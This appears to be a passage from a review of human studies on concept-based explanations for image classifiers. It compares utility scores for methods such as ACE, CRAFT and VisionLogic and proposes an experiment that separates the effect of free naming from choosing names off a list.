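Even a name that everyone agrees on may not help anyone understand the model's decisions. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, developed the utility test that Fel and colleagues later used to compare ACE with CRAFT. People learn to predict a model's decisions on new images rather than name concepts, and a score above 1 means that explanations helped them. Participants don't see the explanations during the test because an explanation can reveal the decision even to someone who has learned nothing about the model. A control group studied heat maps that mark whatever stands out in an image, regardless of the model, to test whether people benefit simply from having part of the image highlighted.

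In three experiments, 1,150 people were shown explanations in the form of heat maps from six methods. The best score was 1.34 for a model that used the background to tell huskies from wolves, and 1.13 for leaves that are hard for non-experts to classify. In the third experiment, where the model had misclassified half of the images, no method scored above 1.00. Standard measures of how faithfully a heat map reflects the model did not predict which heat maps would be useful.

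Colin and colleagues also discuss a different test, probably the one used in HIVE, a 2022 evaluation of visual explanations. Participants saw four predictions, each with its own explanation, and had to identify the correct one. The test measures whether explanations help people notice a model's mistakes, but participants could do well by recognising the object in the image, without learning how the model works.

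Fel and colleagues also compared discovered concepts with these heat maps. With heat maps added to its concepts, CRAFT scored 1.53 for huskies and wolves, higher than any method in the earlier study. For two species of fox, it scored only 0.87. People who saw no explanations did better than those who had studied crops of foxes, even though fox ears and fur are easy to recognise.

A newer study casts doubt on CRAFT's success as well. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, repeated the test with 465 people and adapted sets of images, replacing the leaves with otters and beavers. Their own method, VisionLogic, blurs parts of an image until a feature that contributed to the decision switches off, then shows people the part that made the difference. The last column below is the utility that perfect predictions would have earned:

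| Images | Accuracy without explanations | ACE | CRAFT | VisionLogic | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 68% | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 1.47 |
| Otter or beaver | 89% | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 86% | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.17 |

For huskies and wolves, CRAFT's score fell from 1.53 to 0.89, or from very helpful to slightly harmful. The earlier study's maximum was slightly higher, at 1.62, but this can't explain the drop. The later study used different images and participants, and Geng and colleagues ran CRAFT themselves. In both studies, the researchers' own method did better than the others, as in the tests of BotCL and LCBM. An independent team would need to compare the methods on the same images to determine which works best.

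The maximum matters more for the otters and beavers. People were already right 89 percent of the time without help, so even VisionLogic's 98 percent produced a utility of only 1.10. VisionLogic's advantage over ACE and CRAFT was statistically significant, but Geng and colleagues don't report a significant advantage over no explanation. As with agreement scores, utility scores are hard to interpret without the baseline.

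Even a correct name can be of little use. Geng and colleagues also found that, in one class of images, a vision transformer's feature was active 78.1 percent of the time but was among the few features needed to reproduce the network's decision only 10.0 percent of the time. Someone who named this feature correctly and spotted it in a new image would learn little about the decision. Another feature, in a different network, responded to both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular. The name "fox ears" would therefore help people only with images of foxes.

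People may also fail to draw the right conclusion from a concept they can recognise. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants didn't seem to care whether an explanation suggested that a model had used the background of a scene in its decision. People can easily recognise "background", but they also have to realise that a model relying on it may behave differently in other scenes.

Concepts can be more helpful in text. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), people predicted a model's decisions on one task with 98.3 percent accuracy using the paper's concepts and 83.3 percent using those of an older method. However, they could see the explanations while predicting, so some of the accuracy may come from explanations that revealed the answer.

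None of these image studies collected names from the people who made the predictions, so they can't show whether participants who agree on a concept's name also predict the model's decisions better. Chiaburu and colleagues' survey came closest, but its questions were about the features' responses, not the model's decisions.

### A design with separate groups for each format

A single experiment could measure the effect of the answer format, distinguish the reasons people answer "none", and test whether the names are useful. Each stage would need different participants, because people who have seen a list may repeat its words when they answer freely.

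1. **Choose the displays.** The researchers draw 100 concepts at random from everything the method found. They add ten obvious groups, such as chairs, and ten random mixtures of images. Each display includes weaker responses as well as the strongest ones.
2. **Build the lists.** Thirty people describe 20 displays each in their own words, which gives five descriptions per display. Every display then gets a list of eight labels, made up of words from its own descriptions and words for similar concepts.
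3. **Collect the answers.** Chance decides which of 120 new participants write names and which choose from the lists. Each person sees 20 displays, so every display gets ten free answers and ten list answers. Both groups can say that they see no pattern or that they see one but can't name it, and the list group can also say that the right label is missing.
4. **Check what people saw.** After each answer, everyone chooses which of two new images belongs to the group. The wrong image comes from a similar concept half the time and from an unrelated one the other half.
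5. **Test the names.** Another 120 people try to predict the model's decisions. A quarter of them get the most common free names for the concepts involved, a quarter get the most common list labels, a quarter get names that belong to other concepts, and a quarter get no names.

Both groups in the third step see the same concepts. An unclear concept lowers the scores in both formats, so much of the variation between concepts cancels out when the researchers compare the formats. The random mixtures show how often, in each format, people name something meaningless or agree on it, and the chairs show how much agreement to realistically expect.

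To separate the effect of the list from the effect of scoring, two coders assign each free answer to one of the eight labels or to "other". The coders don't see the images, so they can't favour the answer they believe is right. Suppose agreement is 15 percent when free answers must match word for word, 35 percent after coding, and 60 percent when people choose from the list. Then merging different words accounts for 20 points of the 45-point gap, and showing people the list accounts for the other 25.

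Some of those 25 points of extra agreement may be useful, because a list can remind people of a word that describes exactly what they see. But it can also push them towards a convenient word that doesn't. The last step helps to distinguish these effects. If people predict the model better with the list labels than with the free names, the list probably helped participants find better words. If neither kind of name works better than names taken from other concepts, the extra agreement does not help people predict the model.

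The last step works only if the concepts influence the decisions people have to predict. Researchers should first remove each concept from the model's calculation and record how often the decision changes. Otherwise, a good name for an unimportant concept would look like a bad one.
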